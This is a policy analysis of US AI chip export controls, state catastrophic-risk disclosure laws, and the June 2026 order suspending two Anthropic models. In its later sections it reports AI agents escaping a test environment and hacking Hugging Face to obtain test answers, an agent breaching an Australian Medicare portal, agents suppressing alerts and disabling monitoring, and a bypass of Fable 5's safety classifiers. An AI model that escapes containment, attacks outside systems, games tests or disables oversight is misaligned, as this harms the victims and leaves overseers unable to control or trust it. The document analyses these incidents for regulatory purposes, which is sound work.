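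BIS called training compute a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance and promised to consider better measures. It gave two reasons for setting the threshold at 10^26, which Executive Order 14110 had used without explanation. First, the weights of smaller models were already on computers around the world, so it was too late to control them. Second, government experts agreed that the next generation of models would make dangerous activities significantly easier. The notice gives the experts' conclusion but not the tests behind it, so the second reason is hard to assess.

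Unusually, the entry required no licence for a closed model that was less capable than the best model anyone could download, so its coverage would have shrunk as downloadable models improved. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal the weaker closed model. That makes sense for theft, but the exemption also meant that once a developer published a dangerous model, the government would stop controlling closed models of the same ability. BIS did not control published weights because it judged that, for the time being, their benefits to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks.

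Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule, but on May 13 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to Morrison Foerster, industry and allied governments had protested against it. BIS said that it burdened American companies and damaged relations with the dozens of countries in the last group. None of these objections was about whether someone might steal a model. The decision also removed the only export control on model weights before that control had stopped any transfers.

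### The H20

Nvidia had designed the H20 for China after BIS tightened its chip limits in 2023. The chip performs 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which the lower tier of the 2023 rule began. But it reads its memory at about 4,000 gigabytes per second, faster than the H100. When a language model answers a question, the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory repeatedly, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. The H20 was therefore poor for training models but good for running them, and TPP doesn't measure that difference.

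In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory or connection speed. According to Nvidia's disclosure to investors, officials were concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Officials had much the same worry in the Intel case ten years earlier. Nvidia wrote off about $4.5 billion as a result of the licence requirement.

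Three months later Nvidia said that the government had promised to grant the licences after all. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from these sales. The payments would not keep the chips out of supercomputers, so officials had either stopped believing in that danger or now gave it less weight than other aims. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said on television in July that one aim was to get Chinese developers addicted to American technology. But Beijing urged Chinese companies not to buy the H20, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

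### The H200 and the rule of January 2026

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the US government (law firm Pillsbury, 2026). The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, nearly seven times that of the H20, and faster memory than either.

BIS put the decision into effect on January 15, 2026. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), exporters still need a licence, but officials now review applications case by case if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. These are the results for five chips, calculated from the manufacturers' figures:

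| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Review for sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | case by case |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 | case by case |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | case by case |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | case by case |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | presumption of denial |

In 2022 BIS set its limit just low enough to restrict the A100, and the MI325X falls just under the new limit. Both times, officials seem to have started from a particular product and set the limit to restrict or permit it.

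To get case-by-case review, the exporter has to certify that:

- American customers will not have to wait longer for the chip, and its production will not take factory capacity away from chips for them
- shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it ships to American users of the same product
- the buyer will screen its own customers, so that no blacklisted organisation can use the chips remotely
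- an independent American laboratory will check the chips' performance in the United States before export

The exporter must also list remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. The screening duty applies when a Chinese cloud company rents out its H200s. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains that the exporter must confirm that no banned user will get access, even after the sale. An American exporter has few ways to check this inside a Chinese data centre years later.

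Factories in Taiwan make most of these chips, which therefore have to enter the United States for the laboratory test. There they would presumably be subject to a 25 per cent import tariff that took effect on the same day, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), an article by the law firm Covington. The government could not simply tax the sales, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Chips sent to China directly from another country still face a presumption of denial. Either a wish to inspect the chips or a wish to collect the tariff would explain this arrangement.

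### Two sets of reasons

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, argued in its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that selling the H200 under controlled conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Supporters of this view expect Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips and software to remain customers. Their purchases would fund American research and draw buyers away from Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had called the chip controls "a failure" in May 2025, saying they had encouraged Chinese competitors.

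In the same rule, BIS justified the conditions on national security grounds, writing that they should ensure that China's advanced computing does "not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". The United States could stay ahead while selling China very large numbers of chips, so this standard is much looser than the one Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, set in 2022, when he wanted as large a lead as possible.

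Opponents focus on how many chips China would get. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that well-enforced export controls were "the only thing that can prevent China from getting millions of chips". Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia wants to sell to them, so both companies have a commercial interest in the question. But Amodei's concern about numbers is directly relevant to the condition that caps shipments to China at half of those to American customers. If American customers bought a million H200s, exporters could apply to send 500,000 to China, ten times as many chips as the Diffusion Rule would have allowed most countries over three years.

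The conditions reflect both sets of reasons. Customer screening is meant to keep the chips from the Chinese military. The guarantees about delivery times and factory capacity protect American companies from a shortage, whether or not China poses a military threat.

### DeepSeek and the computing gap

DeepSeek's results gave both sides of the debate over chip controls an argument. The company reported that training V3 on its 2,048 H800s took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or roughly 57 days. On January 20, 2025, a week after the Diffusion Rule took effect, it released R1, a version of V3 trained further in step-by-step reasoning. R1 came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model in mathematics and programming, and the further training took only about 147,000 chip-hours.

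Moonshot, another Chinese developer, also used H800s to train Kimi K2, released in July 2025. The model uses 32 billion parameters per token and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10^24 operations, slightly fewer than V3's. Like DeepSeek, Moonshot published the weights.

R1 is evidence of how much the gap in the 2022 rule mattered, since BIS had left the H800 uncontrolled for a year. Critics cited the model as proof that the controls had failed, but it is weaker evidence of that. DeepSeek itself considered chips a constraint. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In its December 2025 report on a later model, V3.2, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to having less training compute than the leading American companies.

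Estimates of the total from 2025 also point to a large gap. Epoch AI's survey of known AI supercomputers that year found about 75 per cent of their computing power in the United States and 15 per cent in China, though it covered only a minority of the world's machines and Chinese owners had reason to keep theirs secret. In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei's best chip at the time, the Ascend 910C, has a TPP of roughly 12,500, so the most this could add up to is:

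200,000 × 12,500 = 2.5 × 10^9 TPP

The Diffusion Rule would have let a single approved company install twice that in one country by 2027. The 500,000 H200s in the example above would come to 7.9 × 10^9 TPP, about three times Huawei's output for 2025. Huawei has since planned faster chips. It also showed in 2025 that it could train a large model on about 6,000 of its own processors, so the shortage is more of chips than of know-how. The H200 decision is therefore important under either set of reasons, because large sales would do the most both to relieve the shortage and to take business away from Huawei.

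### Chips for rent

A Chinese company that can't buy a chip may be able to rent one in Malaysia. The chip stays there, and only the company's data and results cross the border. For years American export law barely restricted this. BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley.

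Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to supply chips to any company headquartered in China, even for use in a data centre abroad. The Diffusion Rule restated this requirement alongside many new ones, and after BIS shelved the rule, some companies apparently doubted that the earlier requirement still applied. Quartz (2026) describes the question as whether Chinese AI companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia had been able to get high-end chips.

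BIS answered in guidance on May 31, 2026, that the requirement had never lapsed (Greenberg Traurig, *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, 2026). But it also told genuine data-centre operators who otherwise followed the rules that, until further notice, they could keep using the chips they already had (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

This left odd incentives, because the location of the chips makes little difference if the danger is that a Chinese company trains a powerful model. If a Chinese company applied to bring H200s into China, officials would weigh the application on its merits. If its subsidiary wanted the same chips in Malaysia, officials would presume denial. If the company rented them there from a Malaysian company, it generally needed no licence.

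### The November 2026 rule

BIS released a rule on renting remote access to AI chips on November 16, 2026, and the rule took effect three days later. The bureau announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

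Under the new end-use control, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. Officials will review applications case by case. Morrison Foerster point out several features that make the control harder to avoid:

- Linked data centres count as one if they share work over a network as a single system, so an operator can't escape by dividing a cluster between two buildings.
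- If a data centre takes on Chinese customers after it has received its chips, and goes over the threshold, it needs a licence then.
- Building the chips into a foreign-made server doesn't remove the requirement, however small the American share of the server's value.

Data centres already over the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence if they want to keep these customers. Otherwise they may face restrictions on future chip purchases.

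BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes the threat as advanced models that support military and intelligence work. Its examples are better weapons, cyber-espionage, cyberattacks, "algorithmic theft" and "weaponized disinformation". They do not include surveillance, which was one of the three original reasons for the chip limit in 2022.

The control does not apply to commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses what an online shop or social network shows each user. BIS reasonably considers them less of a threat, but they can run on the same chips as a language model. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, develops both. A data centre that rents ByteDance 10,000 chips for recommendations has to know that the company isn't also using them to train a language model. The same need to know a customer's purpose has weakened other end-use controls.

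Another part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. Stan reported that US officials suspect Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, of passing on Nvidia chips. All five countries were in the Diffusion Rule's last group, but they now face no fixed limit on what they can buy. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter export rules.

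Finally, BIS formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, including 4E091, the export entry for model weights. BIS kept the worldwide reach of its rule on foreign-made chips and an exception for chip manufacturing. No new entry replaced 4E091, although the government had restricted two of Anthropic's models by a separate order in June 2026. By November thieves had more valuable weights to steal than in January 2025, so a change in the threat is a poor explanation for the repeal. The repeal fits better with the administration's wish to remove a rule it had disliked from the start.

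### What 12,000,000 TPP can do

BIS describes the rule as preventing computing at a level "that can be used for training or running of advanced SI models". (SI stands for "super intelligence".) The threshold can be checked against that aim:

- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = about 760 H100s
- 760 × 10^15 × 0.4 = about 3 × 10^17 operations per second at 40 per cent of full speed
- 10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^17) = about 3.3 × 10^8 seconds, or more than ten years

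Nobody would spend ten years training a model. To reach 10^26 operations within a month, a developer needs about 100,000 such chips, more than 130 times the threshold, so the threshold is far lower than it needs to be for the most advanced models. In January 2025 BIS had let most buyers outside the embargoed countries buy more than twice the threshold amount every year without a licence, saying that such amounts posed no significant risk. But Chinese companies were never among those buyers, so BIS may simply trust them less.

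The threshold fits a model such as V3 better. On 760 H100s, the 2.8 million chip-hours DeepSeek used to train V3 would take about five months, and the further training for R1 about eight days. A company that stays just under the threshold can still train a model like the ones Chinese military units have asked for, but slowly. To do so in a few weeks, it would need several thousand chips, and the company renting them out would need a licence.

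For running models the threshold is generous. V3 needs about 7.4 × 10^10 operations per token. Chips work less efficiently when they run a model than when they train one, so assume they reach only 5 per cent of full speed:

760 × 10^15 × 0.05 ÷ (7.4 × 10^10) = about 500,000 tokens per second

At 50 tokens per second each, that is 10,000 copies of the model running at once, which is plenty for a campaign of cyber-espionage or disinformation. The copies don't need to exchange data with each other, so a customer could spread them over ten unrelated data centres, each below the threshold. The small military jobs in Chinese procurement records, many of them needing eight chips, are also far below the threshold.

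The threshold therefore works best against Chinese companies that train mid-sized and large models in rented data centres. It does much less against two of the dangers BIS names, cyberattacks and disinformation, because an attacker can carry out both with a finished model and modest hardware. It also spares ordinary cloud customers from filing applications and officials from processing them, which may be why the threshold is not lower. The public can comment on it until January 19, 2027.

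## State laws on catastrophic risk: published plans and incident reports

Since President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on catastrophic AI risk. Each defines a catastrophe by deaths and dollar losses and relies mainly on disclosure to prevent one. Large developers must publish safety plans and report certain incidents to the state. The executive order had required developers to give officials some information about how a model behaves at the American company that trained it. The federal chip rules provide none, since they apply when a chip changes hands or a data centre takes on a Chinese customer.

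### SB 1047 and the veto

California first tried something stricter. SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's bill of 2024, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the number in Biden's order, at a cost of over $100 million. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, it also covered modified versions if someone had spent at least $10 million on them. The bill's term for the danger was "critical harm", which meant any of the following, if a model caused it or materially enabled it:

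- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity

The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Michigan Public (2024) reported that it would also have made companies liable for harms their models caused and required a "kill switch" for models that went rogue. Companies that rented out computing power for training would have had duties too.

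Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) warned that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the large ones, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it would have held large systems to strict standards even for basic tasks, whether or not they were used in high-risk settings.

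The first objection is a reason to cover more models, and the second is a reason to cover fewer. Good evidence supports the first, since some biological design tools cost only about $10,000 to train. But the veto left small models as unregulated as before.

### The experts' answer on thresholds

Newsom asked three experts from Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, to lead a study of the question. The result, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, appeared in June 2025 and calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". It recommends that lawmakers first decide what a policy should achieve and then choose a threshold that suits that goal. They could count a model's users, for example, instead of its training operations. The report also recommends that laws include a way to replace the measure itself, as well as the number, when technology changes.

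On this view, a compute threshold for disclosure determines who has to file documents and doesn't imply that smaller models are safe. That is a reasonable defence of thresholds, but they still leave out the small models that concerned Newsom, as well as some leading models. The report's examples of frontier models in March 2025 include DeepSeek's R1, which took only about a thirtieth of SB 1047's compute threshold to train.

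The experts put more weight on information, recommending published safety information, outside evaluations, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting harm, since even well-designed safety policies cannot prevent every accident. In July 2025 Senator Scott Wiener expanded a new bill, SB 53, to follow this "trust, but verify" approach, according to his announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

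Newsom signed SB 53 exactly one year after the veto, although it used the same threshold as the vetoed bill, 10^26 operations. The new law did not ban risky releases, require a kill switch or impose duties on cloud companies. This suggests the burden on developers mattered more to Newsom than the danger from small models. Legislators conceded in SB 53 that models from smaller companies might pose catastrophic risks in future and that California might then need another law.

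### Three laws with one definition of catastrophe

The full text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do at least one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
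- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

As in Biden's order, the threat can come from a person using a model or from the model itself. Information that people can easily find elsewhere does not count as help with a weapon, and a fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

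New York and Illinois adopted the same definition. The table compares SB 53 with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. A "large developer" exceeds both the compute and revenue thresholds.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
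| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, parts from 2028 |
| Compute threshold | more than 10^26 operations | same | same |
| Revenue threshold | more than $500 million in the previous year | same | same |
| Harms covered | more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | same | same |
| Published safety framework | large developers | large developers | large developers, from 2028 |
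| Internal use | risk summaries to the state, normally every three months | same | same |
| Incident reports | within 15 days of discovery | within 72 hours of a reasonable belief | within 72 hours of a reasonable belief |
| Imminent danger to life | within 24 hours | same | same |
| Independent audit | none | none | yearly, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

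All three laws count the computing used for the original training and any later fine-tuning, but not the computing a model uses when it answers.

New York's law started out tougher. The version legislators passed in 2025 allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Its list of reportable incidents included a critical failure of technical controls, the National Law Review reported. The final text follows California's narrower list of incidents but keeps the 72-hour deadline for reporting them.

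Illinois legislators passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House (LegiScan's *IL SB0315*). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, and blamed Congress and the president for failing to pass a similar law, the Springfield Business Journal reported.

The main addition in Illinois is the audit. California and New York only ask developers to describe how they use outside evaluators, which the law firm Latham & Watkins calls "a self-described policy commitment". In Illinois the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the fee cannot depend on the result. But auditors check whether the company complied with the law and its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

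The same difficulty affects enforcement in California, where the state can fine a large developer for breaking its own published promises but has little to enforce if the developer promises little. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released a coding model, which the company disputed (Fortune 2026). In a September complaint about OpenAI's newer Astra models, the Midas Project, also a watchdog, claimed that the company had committed to publishing assessments of loss-of-control risks and had not done so (Forlini 2026). Outsiders could make these accusations only because SB 53 requires companies to publish their plans.

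The fines are small for companies of this size. A million dollars is 0.2 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer. Under the EU AI Act, a company of that size could face a fine of €15 million.

### Why the laws count revenue

SB 1047 used the cost of training to leave out small companies. The later laws use the developer's revenue, including that of its affiliates, so a small laboratory owned by a big company still counts. California's legislators said in SB 53 that they wanted to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier". Revenue is a sensible measure of who can afford lawyers and safety staff, and outsiders can check it more easily than training compute.

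As a measure of danger, revenue is much weaker. It assumes that the developers of the most dangerous models already have large sales. But a start-up can train a model with investors' money. At 40 per cent of full speed on chips that perform 10^15 operations per second, and an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour:

- 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours
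- 69 million × $2 = about $140 million

Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist, raised about $3 billion before it had a product to sell. A developer with that much funding and no product could train a model above the compute threshold and remain exempt from most of the duties. It would have to publish basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but no risk assessments. It would also have to report critical safety incidents, although the penalty clauses in all three laws apply only to large developers.

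Someone who wants help with a weapon also has reason to look for the model with the weakest safeguards, and that model may not come from a rich company. California at least requires its Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definitions, though only the legislature can change them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its models when they escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were apparently trying to get the answers to the test. About 700 AI agents attacked over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's summary of California's later complaint, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. The agents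 also compromised a customer of Modal Labs, another technology company, according to a Reuters report in the AI Incident Database.

Only California's law was in force. SB 53 requires a report within 15 days of discovering a "critical safety incident", which can be any of four things:

1. Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights, and this causes death or injury. Nobody reported an injury at Hugging Face.
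2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The agents did carry out a cyberattack and evade control, but there is no sign of damage near $1 billion.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or injury. OpenAI lost control, but again without a reported injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such deception.

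The fourth category fits best. OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking rather than deception of the company, so the exception for tests might not apply. But it is debatable whether breaking out of a test environment is deception, and whether this break-in showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Institute for Law & AI found it "far from clear" that the breach triggered any of the three states' reporting duties. A California emergency official told a hearing on August 10 that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

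If the duty had applied, the deadline would have depended on when OpenAI discovered the breach, which is unclear. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, describing more than 17,000 automated actions, but did not yet know who was behind it (KQED). On July 21, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If OpenAI learned of its role on July 16, California's deadline would have been July 31, well after the announcement. A 72-hour deadline would have expired on July 19, two days before the announcement.

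New York and Illinois use the same four categories, so a shorter deadline would not have settled whether the break-in was reportable. The broader list in New York's original bill would have fitted better, because the agents' escape was plainly a failure of technical controls. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Wiener thinks leaving such an attack out of SB 53 was a mistake.

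In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that the company had disclosed the break-in even though the law did not require it to. Stricter rules would burden OpenAI, but they would also apply to its competitors.

### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

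SB 53 was again the only one of the three laws in force, and its fourth category was again the most plausible. The incident's effects were too minor for the categories that require death, injury or catastrophic damage. It would qualify under the fourth if the agent deceived OpenAI and that deception showed a greater risk of catastrophe. If the incident did qualify and OpenAI discovered it by June 30, the company had to report it by July 15. Australian officials heard about it at least six weeks after that date.

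Even a report filed on time might not have reached them, because it would have gone to California's Office of Emergency Services. SB 53 lets state officials pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments. Illinois's law has a similar list. New York's office may share reports with "other governmental entities", which could include foreign ones. None of the three laws generally requires a developer to warn an organisation its model has attacked. Telling the state may help prevent the next incident, but a victim needs to know quickly which systems to repair.

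### A danger inside the company

An export licence could not have stopped either break-in, because there was no shipment for officials to refuse. The agents didn't need to buy chips or send their weights abroad, since OpenAI had already given them computing power in the course of its own work. They acted without their developer's permission, and at Hugging Face they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw.

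The best place to stop such an agent is inside the company, where staff decide which networks it can reach, which passwords it can use and who watches it. Reports from companies can show officials where those precautions fail. The Institute for Law & AI argues that mandatory reports help governments learn more of what companies know, and that real incidents can help settle disagreements about the risks. Aviation authorities collect reports of near-collisions for a similar reason. A law that requires reports only after deaths or enormous damage misses most of these warnings, though a very broad definition of an incident could overwhelm officials with reports of trivial errors.

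Reports also come too late to stop the incident they describe. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about 60 hours, so it could have been over before a 72-hour deadline expired. Rules on internal use can apply earlier. SB 53 requires large developers to assess the risk that a model will circumvent oversight inside the company, and to send summaries of such assessments to the state. This matters for unreleased models, like one of those in the July attack, because a company must publish a transparency report only when it makes a model available to others. However, the summaries are confidential, and a developer can replace the usual three-month schedule with another reasonable one.

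OpenAI took a stronger precaution in August, when it said its upcoming Astra model might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own and paused some internal work on it until it had better security controls (Fortune (2026)). SB 53 can hold a company to such a pause if the company's framework promises one, but does not require the framework to include it.

All these duties depend on the developer noticing what its models do. In October OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, Boone reported. This case is closer to SB 53's fourth category than the Hugging Face attack is, because the agents interfered with the monitoring. But the 15-day reporting period starts only when the company discovers an incident, and an agent that disables monitoring can delay that discovery. SB 53 therefore also protects employees responsible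 for managing these risks if they report serious dangers to the authorities.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under older, general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about its safety practices. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state called the attack "entirely foreseeable". In the state's account, the danger came from a careless company as well as from its disobedient models.

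The complaint also states that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If these figures are right, the public heard about at most a third of the incidents, which supports the case for a broader reporting duty. However, the count gives little indication of how serious each incident was.

OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. The Next Web reported that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's announcement, which gives this reply some support. But the state has to prove that OpenAI handled the problem badly, which can be true even if the problem is common.

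The state is asking each defendant for $2,500 per violation, while SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. It also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. The court orders it has requested could matter more, because a judge could require OpenAI to change how it tests its models, whereas SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines.

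## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models and the federal cyber tests

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models with only a letter, whereas California has to persuade a court to change how OpenAI tests its models. The letter was the first known use of export law to halt access to a named commercial AI model. An executive order President Trump had signed ten days earlier also addressed models that are very good at hacking, but it relied on voluntary tests.

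### Mythos and its restricted release

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview but kept it from the public because of its hacking ability. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the model could find unknown flaws in software that experts had examined for decades and combine them into a working attack by itself. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to 12 American technology and financial companies, and then to about 40 more, so they could repair their software before hackers had similar tools.

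The list of users then grew quickly. Anthropic gave officials a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them abroad, which the administration approved. The company later told officials it had added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for electronic espionage and code-breaking, was already pushing for emergency export controls.

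On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners. Anyone could use Fable 5, but smaller AI systems called classifiers screened for dangerous requests and blocked them. Someone who got past these safeguards might be able to use the hacking ability that Anthropic had withheld from the public in April.

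### Four days on the market

Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, soon found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on June 11. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Officials spent hours the next day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes. The Commerce Department's letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., required a licence before any foreign national could use either model anywhere, including in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that the requirement covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way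 to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

### The legal authority

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence and takes effect at once. Officials had used such a letter in 2022 to stop Nvidia's sales of the A100 to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an alert by a law firm, identifies two legal grounds in the letter to Anthropic:

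- a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security
- a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia

The regulation concerns certain countries, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country. It was also doubtful whether using a model over the internet is an export. Revealing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export", but a Fable user only sends a question and gets an answer, while the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that BIS had long treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Even the control on model weights that BIS had stopped enforcing in 2025 didn't cover ordinary online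 use.

The government could reply that access might give away the technology after all, because a foreign laboratory could copy a model's abilities by training its own model on the answers. It could also reply, as Rozenshtein (2026) suggests in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, that the answers themselves might count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to build or use hacking tools. The second reply is harder to make because the letter restricted the models as a whole, not particular kinds of answer.

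An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. A week later the government withdrew the controls. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that "is informed" letters don't need formal approval from the other departments that review licence applications, according to S&P Global (2026). Commerce could therefore issue the letter quickly, but fewer people had a chance to question it.

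### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, gave the fullest public account of the government's reasons. He said that a trusted partner of both sides had shown that the bypass allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic refused to fix it because it cared more about keeping its product on sale. An official told Axios that other companies' models did not reach the level of Mythos, and that any model that did would have to go through the administration so that the government could strengthen its own defences first. On this reasoning, even a short delay was useful.

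The government may have had a second reason for the order. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites an unnamed person who said officials suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their talks about the bypass and the controls.

Anthropic objected that the bypass had revealed only a few minor flaws, all already known. It later tested other models on the same material. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws, and that all eight models it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. The company also argued that nobody knows how to make safeguards that can't be bypassed, so the government's standard would stop every leading developer from releasing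 new models. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

Anthropic ran these comparisons itself and had a lot of money at stake, but it named the other models, so its claim is fairly easy to check. The government has published no evidence. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read Amazon's report, called the government's response "way out of line with what's actually in the research report".

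Anthropic and the officials were partly judging different things. Anthropic assessed how much this bypass added to what hackers could already do, and it seems to have added very little. Officials worried about what hackers would gain by getting past all of the safeguards. That worry is reasonable even if Anthropic was right about Amazon's finding, although testers had not found such a general bypass.

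Politics makes the motive for the June order harder to judge. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company tried to keep its models out of autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Sacks denied any connection between that dispute and the order. Anthropic had itself described its Mythos models as too dangerous for general release, so officials had reason to take the danger seriously whatever they thought of the company.

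### Why a nationality rule fitted badly

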